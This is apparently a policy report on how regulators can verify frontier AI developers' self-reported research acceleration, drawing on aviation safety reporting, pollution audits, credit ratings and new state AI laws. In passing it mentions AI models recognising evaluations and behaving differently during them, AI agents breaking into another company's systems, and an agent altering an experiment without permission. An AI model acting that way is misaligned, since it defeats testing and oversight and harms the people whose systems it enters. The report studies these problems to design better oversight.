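ASRS reports can show that something happens, and often why, but not reliably how often. The number of reports rises when there are more incidents, or when more people know about the system or want the waiver. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall is almost no evidence about whether the average flight became safer.

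NASA also surveyed pilots separately to estimate how often safety-related events occurred and whether they were becoming more common (National Academies, *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service*, 2009). However, a review advised against using the results to measure either rates or trends (Wood, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, 2009).

A law on AI research acceleration could require every frontier developer to report, which would remove the bias that arises when reporting is voluntary. But a pilot filing a safety report describes an event, while a developer would have to estimate a quantity and could choose among a range of plausible values. Separating reports from obligations and penalties removes a reason to choose a low value, but doesn't give the recipient a new way to check the estimate.

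### When publication is the cost

Reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, became expensive for companies even though they set no limits on what the companies could do. Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report every year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant.

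A high figure does not in itself break any rule, but journalists, neighbours and investors can read it. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the agency first released the figures. A company could respond by polluting less or by reporting less, and the law made under-reporting fairly easy because it accepted reasonable estimates and required no new monitoring.

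In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton later compared the air emissions that companies reported with readings from the agency's own air monitors. When companies reported large declines, the monitors did not always show matching ones. The researchers also tested the numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of data where 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

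This evidence doesn't show which plants under-reported, or whether they did so deliberately. Air monitors also pick up traffic and sources too small to have to report, and an engineer can make an honest error in an estimate. Still, the evidence shows that publicly reported figures can be inaccurate even when they carry no legal consequences. The researchers were also fortunate to have monitors that the reporting companies didn't control.

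If reports are published, an AI developer could be tempted to overstate or understate its capabilities, since a high figure may please investors but alarm voters. Confidential filing removes both pressures, so the developer has to think mainly about what the government might do.

### A 20% chance of later use

Suppose a legislature promises that reported figures will carry no obligations, and a developer only partly believes it. The developer sees a 20% chance that an accurate figure above 2.0x will later bring the $500 million obligation of the worked example, and no such chance if it reports just under 2.0x. The expected cost of an accurate report is then 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million. With the same $1 billion penalty and the same detection rule, under-reporting pays when

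1,000 × 5e² < 100, so e < √0.02 ≈ 0.14.

A developer at 2.1x would gain $50 million on average by filing the low figure. Other degrees of trust give these results:

| Chance of later use, as the developer sees it | Expected cost of an accurate report | Band in which under-reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500M | 2.00x to 2.32x |
| 50% | $250M | 2.00x to 2.22x |
| 20% | $100M | 2.00x to 2.14x |
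| 5% | $25M | 2.00x to 2.07x |
| 1% | $5M | 2.00x to 2.03x |

The band shrinks with the square root of the expected cost, so a promise that the developer considers 80% reliable removes only a little over half of it. If a false report carries fixed costs of $10 million, under-reporting stops being profitable once the developer sees less than a 2% chance that the promise will be broken, which is a demanding standard for a political promise.

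A developer's incentive to under-report depends on how much its report changes the probability of the obligation. It might expect a 50% chance of the obligation if it reports accurately and a 30% chance if it under-reports, because the legislature may act on other evidence. Under-reporting then lowers the chance by only 20 percentage points. The more outsiders already know about a company's pace, the less it gains by hiding its own estimate.

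The calculation also assumes that developers can still be penalized for lying. If the ban on use kept reports out of every legal proceeding, it would also keep them out of a case about a false report. The developer would then risk nothing by under-reporting, and even slight distrust of the regulator's promise would make the low figure attractive. A workable ban therefore needs an exception for false reports, but that exception creates a risk for honest developers. When estimates are this uncertain, a hostile regulator could allege misreporting as a way to use figures it had promised not to use.

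### What could make the promise credible

In March 1979, within three years of the FAA's promise to waive sanctions, the agency's head, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would withdraw the waiver. He argued that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they thought they had come close to a violation.

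The president of the airline pilots' union warned that no pilot would provide details if the FAA could then build a case against him, although Bond had not proposed to let the FAA see who had reported. Eisenbraun treats the warning as a misunderstanding, since the FAA would still have needed evidence from elsewhere. But a reporter who misunderstands a change may still stop reporting. After a congressional hearing, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report, where it had previously covered everyone involved in the incident. It also wrote the ban on using the reports into federal regulations.

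NASA received about 5,000 reports a year before the change and now receives about twenty times as many. Some of that growth probably comes from online filing and from airlines' own disclosure programmes, which pass reports to NASA. Nobody can tell from the total how many reports the dispute discouraged.

A statutory ban on using reports this way is harder to reverse than a regulatory one, because the agency that wants the information can't change a statute alone. The ban should also cover information derived from the reports, as the aviation rule does. Otherwise an agency could read a figure of 2.4x, send inspectors to the company and impose the obligation based on what they found. American prosecutors who compel testimony in exchange for immunity must prove that any evidence they use against the witness came from an independent source. A law on acceleration could put the same burden on the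 regulator.

Even a perfect ban of this kind leaves a large gap, because a legislature that learns that the leading developer has reached 2.4x can pass a new law with a threshold at 2.0x and order a fresh measurement. The protected report would then have led to the obligation without anyone using it as evidence against the company. One legislature generally can't stop a later one from doing this. A pilot has little reason to worry about it, because one report among a hundred thousand will rarely change the law, but a report from one of a few frontier developers easily could.

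Sending reports to a body separate from the regulator also helps. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that government recipients have good information security, technical expertise, independence, and the legal authority to design and carry out policy responses. That legal authority conflicts with the aviation model, in which pilots trusted NASA partly because it had no such authority over them. One of the paper's candidates, the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed), is closer to NASA's position because it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency that does not police companies.

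NASA also destroys the original reports, so no future administrator can recover the names. This is a stronger protection than any promise about how the agency will behave, but it would work poorly for AI because an investigator needs the original figure to prove that it was false. The developer could instead keep the figure and its supporting evidence under seal, while the recipient holds a digital fingerprint of the file. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. A later legislature could still order the developer to unseal the file, but it would have to do so publicly.

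### California's confidential summaries

California already collects confidential information about AI systems that developers use internally. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides the filing portal.

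An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internally used models public. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries. The office must let only staff with a specific need see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. These limits shield developers from the sort of publicity that followed the Toxics Release Inventory.

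The aviation rule allows anonymised reports to circulate widely but forbids the FAA to use them for enforcement. California's SB 53 restricts the circulation of developers' summaries but sets no limit on what officials may do with them, so a developer could reasonably expect a troubling summary to lead to questions, an investigation or a new bill.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into effect, that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for future policies. They add that California will need to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. A government that collects reports to shape policy can't sincerely promise that they will have no influence on it. It could make a narrower promise, for example that no duty will apply to a developer because of a figure it reported before the duty existed. That would give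 little protection to a company whose research is still speeding up, because next year's figure would bring it under the duty anyway.

The summaries may also contain no acceleration figure. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company could double the pace of its research and not treat the speed itself as such a risk. The law requires developers to summarise whatever assessments they have made, so a developer that has not linked acceleration to catastrophe has nothing about it to summarise.

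### Anonymity among a handful of companies

Kolt and colleagues propose tiered disclosure, in which governments would receive information about how developers build and deploy models, including training methods and capabilities. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and developers would have to share their own information to receive any from other developers. This would protect commercial secrets from competitors and give developers something in return for reporting.

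An acceleration figure fits awkwardly into these tiers because it describes both a commercial advantage and a risk. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. More importantly, the tiers determine who sees a figure but do not restrict how it is used. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments could respond by, among other things, recommending new regulatory standards, such as changes to computing thresholds. A developer that fears this response gains little from having its figure kept from competitors.

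*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the same project from IAPS, one of the institutes involved, proposes anonymizing some potentially damaging information so that nobody could attribute it to a particular developer. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they would get back gradually as they take part in good faith. Because the deposit would bind only the developers, preventing later use of the reports would still require something that binds the government.

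Aviation organisations would not support ASRS until the FAA excluded airline names and the make and model of aircraft from the database, as well as pilots' names. Readers could still learn a great deal from what was left because there were thousands of reports a year. But a report on AI research that omitted the company, the model and how staff used it would contain little more than a number.

Averaging the reported figures doesn't hide them well either. Suppose five developers report 1.3x, 1.4x, 1.6x, 1.9x and 2.4x, and the recipient publishes only the average, 1.72x. Anyone who knows four of the figures can calculate the fifth: 5 × 1.72 − (1.3 + 1.4 + 1.6 + 1.9) = 2.4. Outsiders won't usually know four exact figures, but they could estimate them from published assessments, staff surveys and comments to investors. For this reason, statistical agencies often withhold totals that come from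 only a few companies. Publishing only the highest figure would be worse, because most people in the industry could guess whose it was.

Pooling reduces each developer's influence on the result. With five developers, an understatement of 0.3 by one of them lowers the average by only 0.06. Suppose this cuts the chance that an accurate report will trigger the obligation from 20% to 4%, and the expected cost from $100 million to $20 million. But if the recipient can't match figures to companies, it will also struggle to check them. If the constant in the detection rule fell from 5 to 1, developers would still profit from under-reporting by up to √(20/1,000) ≈ 0.14, the same as before.

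The recipient could instead know who filed each figure and show the rest of the government only the average. That would preserve the checks, but the figures would no longer be anonymous, so developers would have to trust the recipient to keep them confidential. Anonymous reporting is more promising for accounts of particular failures, such as an AI agent that altered an experiment without permission, provided the details don't identify the company.

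### What a government could do with protected reports

One objection is that information has little value if no one may act on it. Bond made a similar complaint about ASRS in 1979, saying that the FAA already knew about most of the reported problems and that all its regional directors agreed. An advisory committee with members from across aviation concluded that the system had been useful, though the committee represented many of the groups that wanted to keep the waiver.

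The alerts are better evidence of its value. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 of them. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a discrepancy between two navigation charts. Neither organisation needed to identify or punish the person who had filed the report.

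Aviation can separate reporting from obligation because the person who reports a hazard is often not the one who has to fix it. For example, a pilot reports a confusing marking and the airport repaints it. A developer that reports a high figure for AI research acceleration would itself have to slow down, improve its security or accept more supervision. Protecting the developer from obligations triggered by its own report therefore rules out the most direct responses.

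A government could still use protected figures to decide how many technical experts to hire, how urgently to strengthen the computer security of hospitals and power grids, or how much to spend on better measurements. These uses are a reasonable argument for collecting figures before any threshold exists, but they would not satisfy a legislature that wants particular safeguards in place when a developer reaches 2.0x.

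To impose a duty based on a developer's capabilities, the regulator would need a capability measurement that did not come from the protected report. A ban on derived use would also prevent the regulator from using the report to choose which developer to examine. It could avoid that problem by measuring every frontier developer on the same fixed schedule, which is practical because there are so few.

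## Who picks, pays and checks the outside assessor

A regulator that can't rely on a developer's own figure can use an outside assessor to measure or check it. But in many industries, the company being assessed hires and pays the assessor, so an assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to report what the company wants to hear. That reason is stronger or weaker depending on who selects the assessor, who pays, who grants access to the evidence, and who checks the assessor's work.

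### Shopping for a low estimate

A company that chooses its assessor can get a low figure even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a developer's true acceleration is 2.2x and the legal threshold is 2.0x. Five competent assessors would each produce an estimate that is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2. An assessor picked at random would put the developer below 2.0x about 16% of the time. If the developer can find out what all five would estimate before hiring one, there is about a 58% chance that at least one estimate is below 2.0x, and the lowest of the five averages 1.97x. By hiring an assessor whose estimate is below the threshold, the developer can avoid the $500 million obligation in the worked example.

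A developer that picks its own assessor doesn't need to see the estimates in advance to get a low one. It only has to know whose method tends to give low results, for example because the method leaves out unreleased models. These assessors will get more work, and the others will notice.

A lenient assessor can also be worse than none, because a developer accused of under-reporting can cite a favourable assessment in its defence. If that lowered the constant in the detection rule from 5 to 2, the band of developers that gain by under-reporting would widen from 0.32 to 0.50. If a rigorous assessor instead raised the constant to 20, the band would shrink to 0.16.

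### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change assessors' incentives comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and many choose and pay a private firm to do it. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

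Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under a new system with four parts:

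1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

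Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not know this might happen. For airborne particles, the auditors had put 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% above it. The auditors had also placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. The worked example predicts this bunching below a threshold, but here the auditors produced it on the plants' behalf. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

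The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. More honest firms signing up can't fully explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of plants just below the limit for airborne particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

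About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to improve. Likewise, measuring AI research acceleration accurately would change developers' behaviour only where the result had consequences for them.

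The experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat readings had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced all three together. They argue that each would be weak alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would be less effective if plants could keep choosing auditors known to be lenient. Auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy a year later, and reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise it separately, so another change at the same time might explain the rise.

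### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the large agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, a few years after Moody's. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came from bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

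Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support this. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found a wider gap in ratings where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other examined one agency's ratings of complex debt securities, and found that the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that had issued them.

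A rating agency collects its fee long before a default might expose a bad rating, which can take years. This delay weakens the agencies' long-standing argument that their reputations keep them honest because investors would ignore an agency that was often wrong. An assessor of AI research acceleration would have even less reason to fear for its reputation, because no later event would reveal the true figure.

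Charging the users of the information is difficult. An investor can share a rating with others who haven't paid for it, and a published assessment of an AI developer would benefit everyone, whether or not they helped fund it. If the developer shouldn't pay the assessor directly, the money probably has to come from taxes, donations or a compulsory industry levy.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

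The FAA lacks the staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and paid these employees.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

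In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this role and assign its own staff to advise them. The law also bars manufacturers from interfering with their work, and limits delegation for new safety-critical features that the FAA has not yet reviewed. The manufacturer still pays the employees, so the reforms depend on the FAA having enough expertise of its own to judge the people it approves and recognise what it shouldn't delegate. An AI regulator that left all technical work to assessors would struggle to do either.

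### Paying assessors for what they find

Paying an assessor for each case of under-reporting it uncovers is one way to counter its wish to please the developer. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study such bounties for private regulators of AI companies. In the model, companies see whether a regulator has invested in good detection before they choose how careful to be. If good detection makes the companies behave safely, the regulator finds no violations, earns no bounties and can't recover its costs. It therefore has no reason to invest, and without good detection the companies have less reason to be careful.

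Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose instead that an assessor is paid only a $50 million bounty for finding an under-report. A thorough assessment costs the assessor $10 million, a lax one costs nothing and finds nothing, and the developer under-reports only when its assessor is lax. A thorough assessor then finds no under-report and loses $10 million, so it does better to be lax.

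Now suppose the assessor instead receives a fee of $20 million, which it forfeits if the regulator discovers a missed under-report. A thorough assessor keeps $10 million after costs. If q is the chance that the regulator discovers the miss, a lax assessor keeps $20 million × (1 − q) on average. Thorough work pays better when

20 − 10 > 20 × (1 − q), so q > 50%.

Doubling the fee to $40 million would lower the required chance to 25%. A regulator that rarely checks can therefore compensate by paying more, but no fee will work if it never checks. Bova and colleagues also warn that very generous payments can lead to overregulation where the risks are low.

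Their result comes from a simulation with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and a real market with a handful of developers might behave differently. Still, the Gujarat experiment avoided the bounty problem in practice. It paid auditors for matching the repeat readings, so an auditor could earn the top fee as easily at a clean plant as at a dirty one.

### What the new AI laws and pledges provide

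Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to examine their compliance with the law and their internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the independent audit requirement as unique among the state laws on frontier AI. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later.

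In Illinois, the developer selects and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. The developer must also give the auditor reasonably necessary materials without redactions, subject to security precautions. The auditor must disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California bill analysis that also covers Illinois. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the audit reports, while the public gets summaries.

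The ban on payment by results stops a developer from paying more for a favorable audit, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year if it dislikes the findings. In a required compliance audit, the auditor could also conclude that a company had followed its published safety framework without estimating how much AI speeds up the company's research.

California signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations must be free of control by the companies they assess, but may charge them a reasonable market rate as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and the law gives the organisations no right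 of access to a developer's systems or records. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under an approved standard as relevant, though not conclusive. This is a developer's main legal incentive to be audited, and it also gives developers a reason to want a favourable result.

The companion law, AB 1405, does more to check the assessors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may sell the AI audits that the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. This should deter blatant fraud, but an auditor's subtle leniency in an estimate may never prompt a complaint. The random repeat readings in Gujarat did not depend on complaints.

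| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who grants access | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Plants, under a court-ordered audit scheme | Engineering colleges, which repeated a fifth of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Developer, as the law requires | State officials, who can read the reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer, at market rates | Developer, by agreement | State agency, which can remove auditors |
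| METR's assessments | Developer and METR, by agreement | Donors, with some computing from developers | Developer, by agreement | No designated body |

METR, which assessed Anthropic in November 2026, does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. It still depends on them for access, since a developer can decline to invite it back or limit what it sees. METR also needs computing power. Earlier in 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the investigation used about $400,000 of OpenAI's services, which OpenAI provided free. Part of the work relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. None of this shows that METR softened its conclusions. Its criticism of Anthropic's public risk report suggests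 that it is willing to displease a developer it assesses, but a lasting system should not depend on one organisation's willingness to do that.

Developers have also made voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor. The accord has no legal force, so it can't stop signatories from replacing an auditor whose conclusions they dislike.

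Embedded evaluators could learn much more than visitors who see only prepared material, but they may also come to share their hosts' outlook. Duflo and colleagues mention research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results show that better terms can still greatly improve reporting, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

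As of December 2026, no frontier developer had undergone a mandatory audit under these laws. The Illinois audits were more than a year away, and California still had to write its criteria. Virginia's law on independent verification organisations had taken effect in July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). In their November guide to California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues wrote that the state would need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

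Proposals from mid-2026 go further. Under a draft federal bill, a government centre would license auditors, receive their results and discipline them, but developers would still hire the auditors. Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. In June, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing that would cover automated AI research. Pooled funding combined with random assignment and repeat checks would come close to the Gujarat system, but no government has adopted that combination for AI.

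### Secrets, scarce experts and job offers

An assessor that sees a developer's unredacted research records could leak them. Four business and technology associations asked for auditors to have a duty to protect trade secrets, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic's proposal would forbid evaluators from copying, keeping or disclosing confidential information but leave them largely free to publish criticism.

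A developer with the final say over what counts as confidential could remove a damaging finding along with a genuine secret. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would comment publicly on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. A regulator could go further by reading both the full and redacted versions and ordering the developer to restore anything it removed without good reason.

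Random assignment makes secrecy harder to maintain, because a developer might be assigned an assessor with close ties to a competitor. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting each developer reject one candidate. In the example with five assessors, a developer that knew each assessor's likely estimate would reject the one with the highest, and the remaining four estimates would average about 2.14x. This would distort the result much less than letting the developer choose freely, in which case it could expect an estimate of 1.97x.

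There may not be five qualified assessors, however. The same associations called the network of AI auditors "virtually non-existent", without agreed procedures or enough resources for complex audits. That is good reason to doubt that every company using AI could soon get a serious audit. The shortage matters less for assessing a few frontier developers, which would require only a few strong teams. In Gujarat, a fee almost twice the going rate attracted more audit firms than the experiment could use. Those firms were already certified, though, whereas AI assessors would have to recruit people the developers also want to hire.

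This competition creates another conflict of interest, because assessors may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. The finance scholars Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before they moved, but found no such inflation in their ratings of other companies. People also change employers easily in AI policy. Of the writers and advisers behind the guide by Singer and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries. They were not assessing these organisations, but assessors will come from the same small field.

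An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, and bars audits where a relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The narrower ban leaves more people available to audit, but an auditor can still try to impress the company during the audit and apply for a job there the week after it ends. A longer ban would prevent this but make auditors harder to recruit, since a specialist who assessed several leading developers in one year could be barred from most of the best-paid jobs in the field. A central pool could compensate assessors for the year in which they can't take those jobs. This would be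 expensive per person but affordable for a few small teams.

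## What an outside assessor can measure inside an AI developer

Even an independent assessor with good incentives depends on evidence that the developer produces. Reported figures can change a lot when people with a stake in them stop handling the data, as happened with air monitoring in China. Local officials with pollution targets to meet had been able to alter monitoring stations' readings before they reached the national authorities. In the early 2010s, the central government began switching stations to automatic systems that sent readings straight to those authorities. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared reports from 654 stations just before and just after the switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, a standard measure of airborne particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher, with no matching jump in satellite measurements. The earlier reports had apparently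 left out about a quarter of the pollution.

Automatic equipment didn't end the cheating. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an blocked the air inlets of some monitors with cotton gauze, so the instruments gave accurate readings of filtered air rather than of the city's air.

Volkswagen cheated on US emissions tests by giving its diesel cars software that detected the official laboratory test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. It did not tamper with the measuring equipment. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory.

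Both kinds of cheating are possible at an AI developer, because its staff handle nearly all the records and it can prepare for any test it knows about in advance. A test result can also be wrong without anyone at the company intending it, since AI models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, as Pistillo and colleagues note. An assessor therefore needs records that the work itself creates, and has to examine models in the form the company's researchers use.

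### Counting the work that AI does

Automation levels, which Anthropic publishes, measure how much of the research AI carries out and how closely people direct it. The result depends on what counts as a task. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks. If the company recorded each of the other 74 as two smaller tasks, AI would lead 26 of 174, or 15%, without any change in the work. A developer could also lower the result by sampling an earlier month, or by grading a task as closely directed when a person only briefly looked at it.

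A company-wide share also does not show how AI-led tasks are distributed across teams, even when nobody manipulates it. If a developer has 20 research programmes of equal size, and AI leads every task in one of them and none in the others, the company-wide share is 5%, which looks negligible. Likewise, Anthropic's 26% could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every team, or all the tasks in about a quarter of the teams.

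The second case would matter much more for acceleration, because a fully automated line of work never has to wait for a person. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. If one line of research eliminated all that waiting, its sessions could in principle finish up to five times as fast, but the company-wide share would barely change.

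An assessor should therefore ask for results broken down by line of research and by the kind of work AI does in each. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish between carrying out research, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They want a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would write a common reporting standard. The measures they suggest focus on review and decisions, because AI already does most of the work of carrying out research. Anthropic's automatic monitors, for example, flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. For decisions, they separate choosing what to investigate from approving steps that are hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run. In one recent Anthropic project, AI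 agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

The agents' logs are the best check on all of this. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave such extensive records that their work can be easier to audit than the same work by people. An assessor could draw its own sample of tasks from the logs without telling the company beforehand which weeks it would choose. People or another company's model could then grade the tasks. The assessor would also need access to staff messages, since much of the direction people give never appears in an agent's log.

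The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure, because software companies keep a complete history of changes to their code. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. But as this share approaches 100%, it rises very little even when the share that people write halves, as it does when AI's share goes from 90% to 95% and again from 95% to 97.5%.

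A developer that wanted to report a low share of AI-written code could count only the code in finished products, excluding the short scripts that researchers write for experiments. It could also credit people with all the code in any file they had edited. An assessor could detect either choice by reading the change history alongside the agents' logs, but neither record would show how useful the code was. Anthropic warns that an eightfold rise in the lines of code its engineers produce per day "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

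### Asking researchers and timing them

Staff surveys can pick up gains that never appear in code, such as quicker analysis or better experiments. But the answers depend on how people interpret the question. Redwood Research offers one precise definition, in which a 4x productivity gain means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work from its technical staff in every hour. Few people answering a quick poll are likely to have that comparison in mind. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the 12x average at Anthropic came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated that average as very loose evidence.

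People also misjudge their own speed. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. The tools made them about 19% slower, but they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-assessments. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a later survey of 349 technical workers, in which the typical respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubted that the effect was that large.

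A developer could get a low answer by running its survey just before staff receive a stronger model, or by sending it mainly to teams that use AI little. Timing can make a large difference. The Indian Express reports that the 12x figure was double what Anthropic's staff had estimated a few months earlier, when they were using an older model. To check a survey, an assessor would need the individual responses, the list of people invited, the date each person got access to each model, and any earlier surveys the company didn't report. The assessor could also run its own survey and promise staff that their managers would never see the answers.

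Controlled trials avoid self-assessment by timing tasks done with and without AI. They need many tasks because research tasks vary widely in length. If the natural logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1, a trial with n tasks in each group measures the speed-up with a standard error of about √(2/n). Reducing that error to 10% takes 200 tasks per group, and a fast-improving model may be obsolete before the researchers have finished them. Trials also become harder to run as AI improves, since fewer people will agree to work without it and those who do may be unusual.

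A developer could understate the effect of AI by choosing tasks where it helps least, or giving participants a weaker model than they normally use. It could also run several trials and report only the lowest result. Registering each trial's tasks and model with the assessor before the trial begins would expose all three tactics.

### Computing power for experiments

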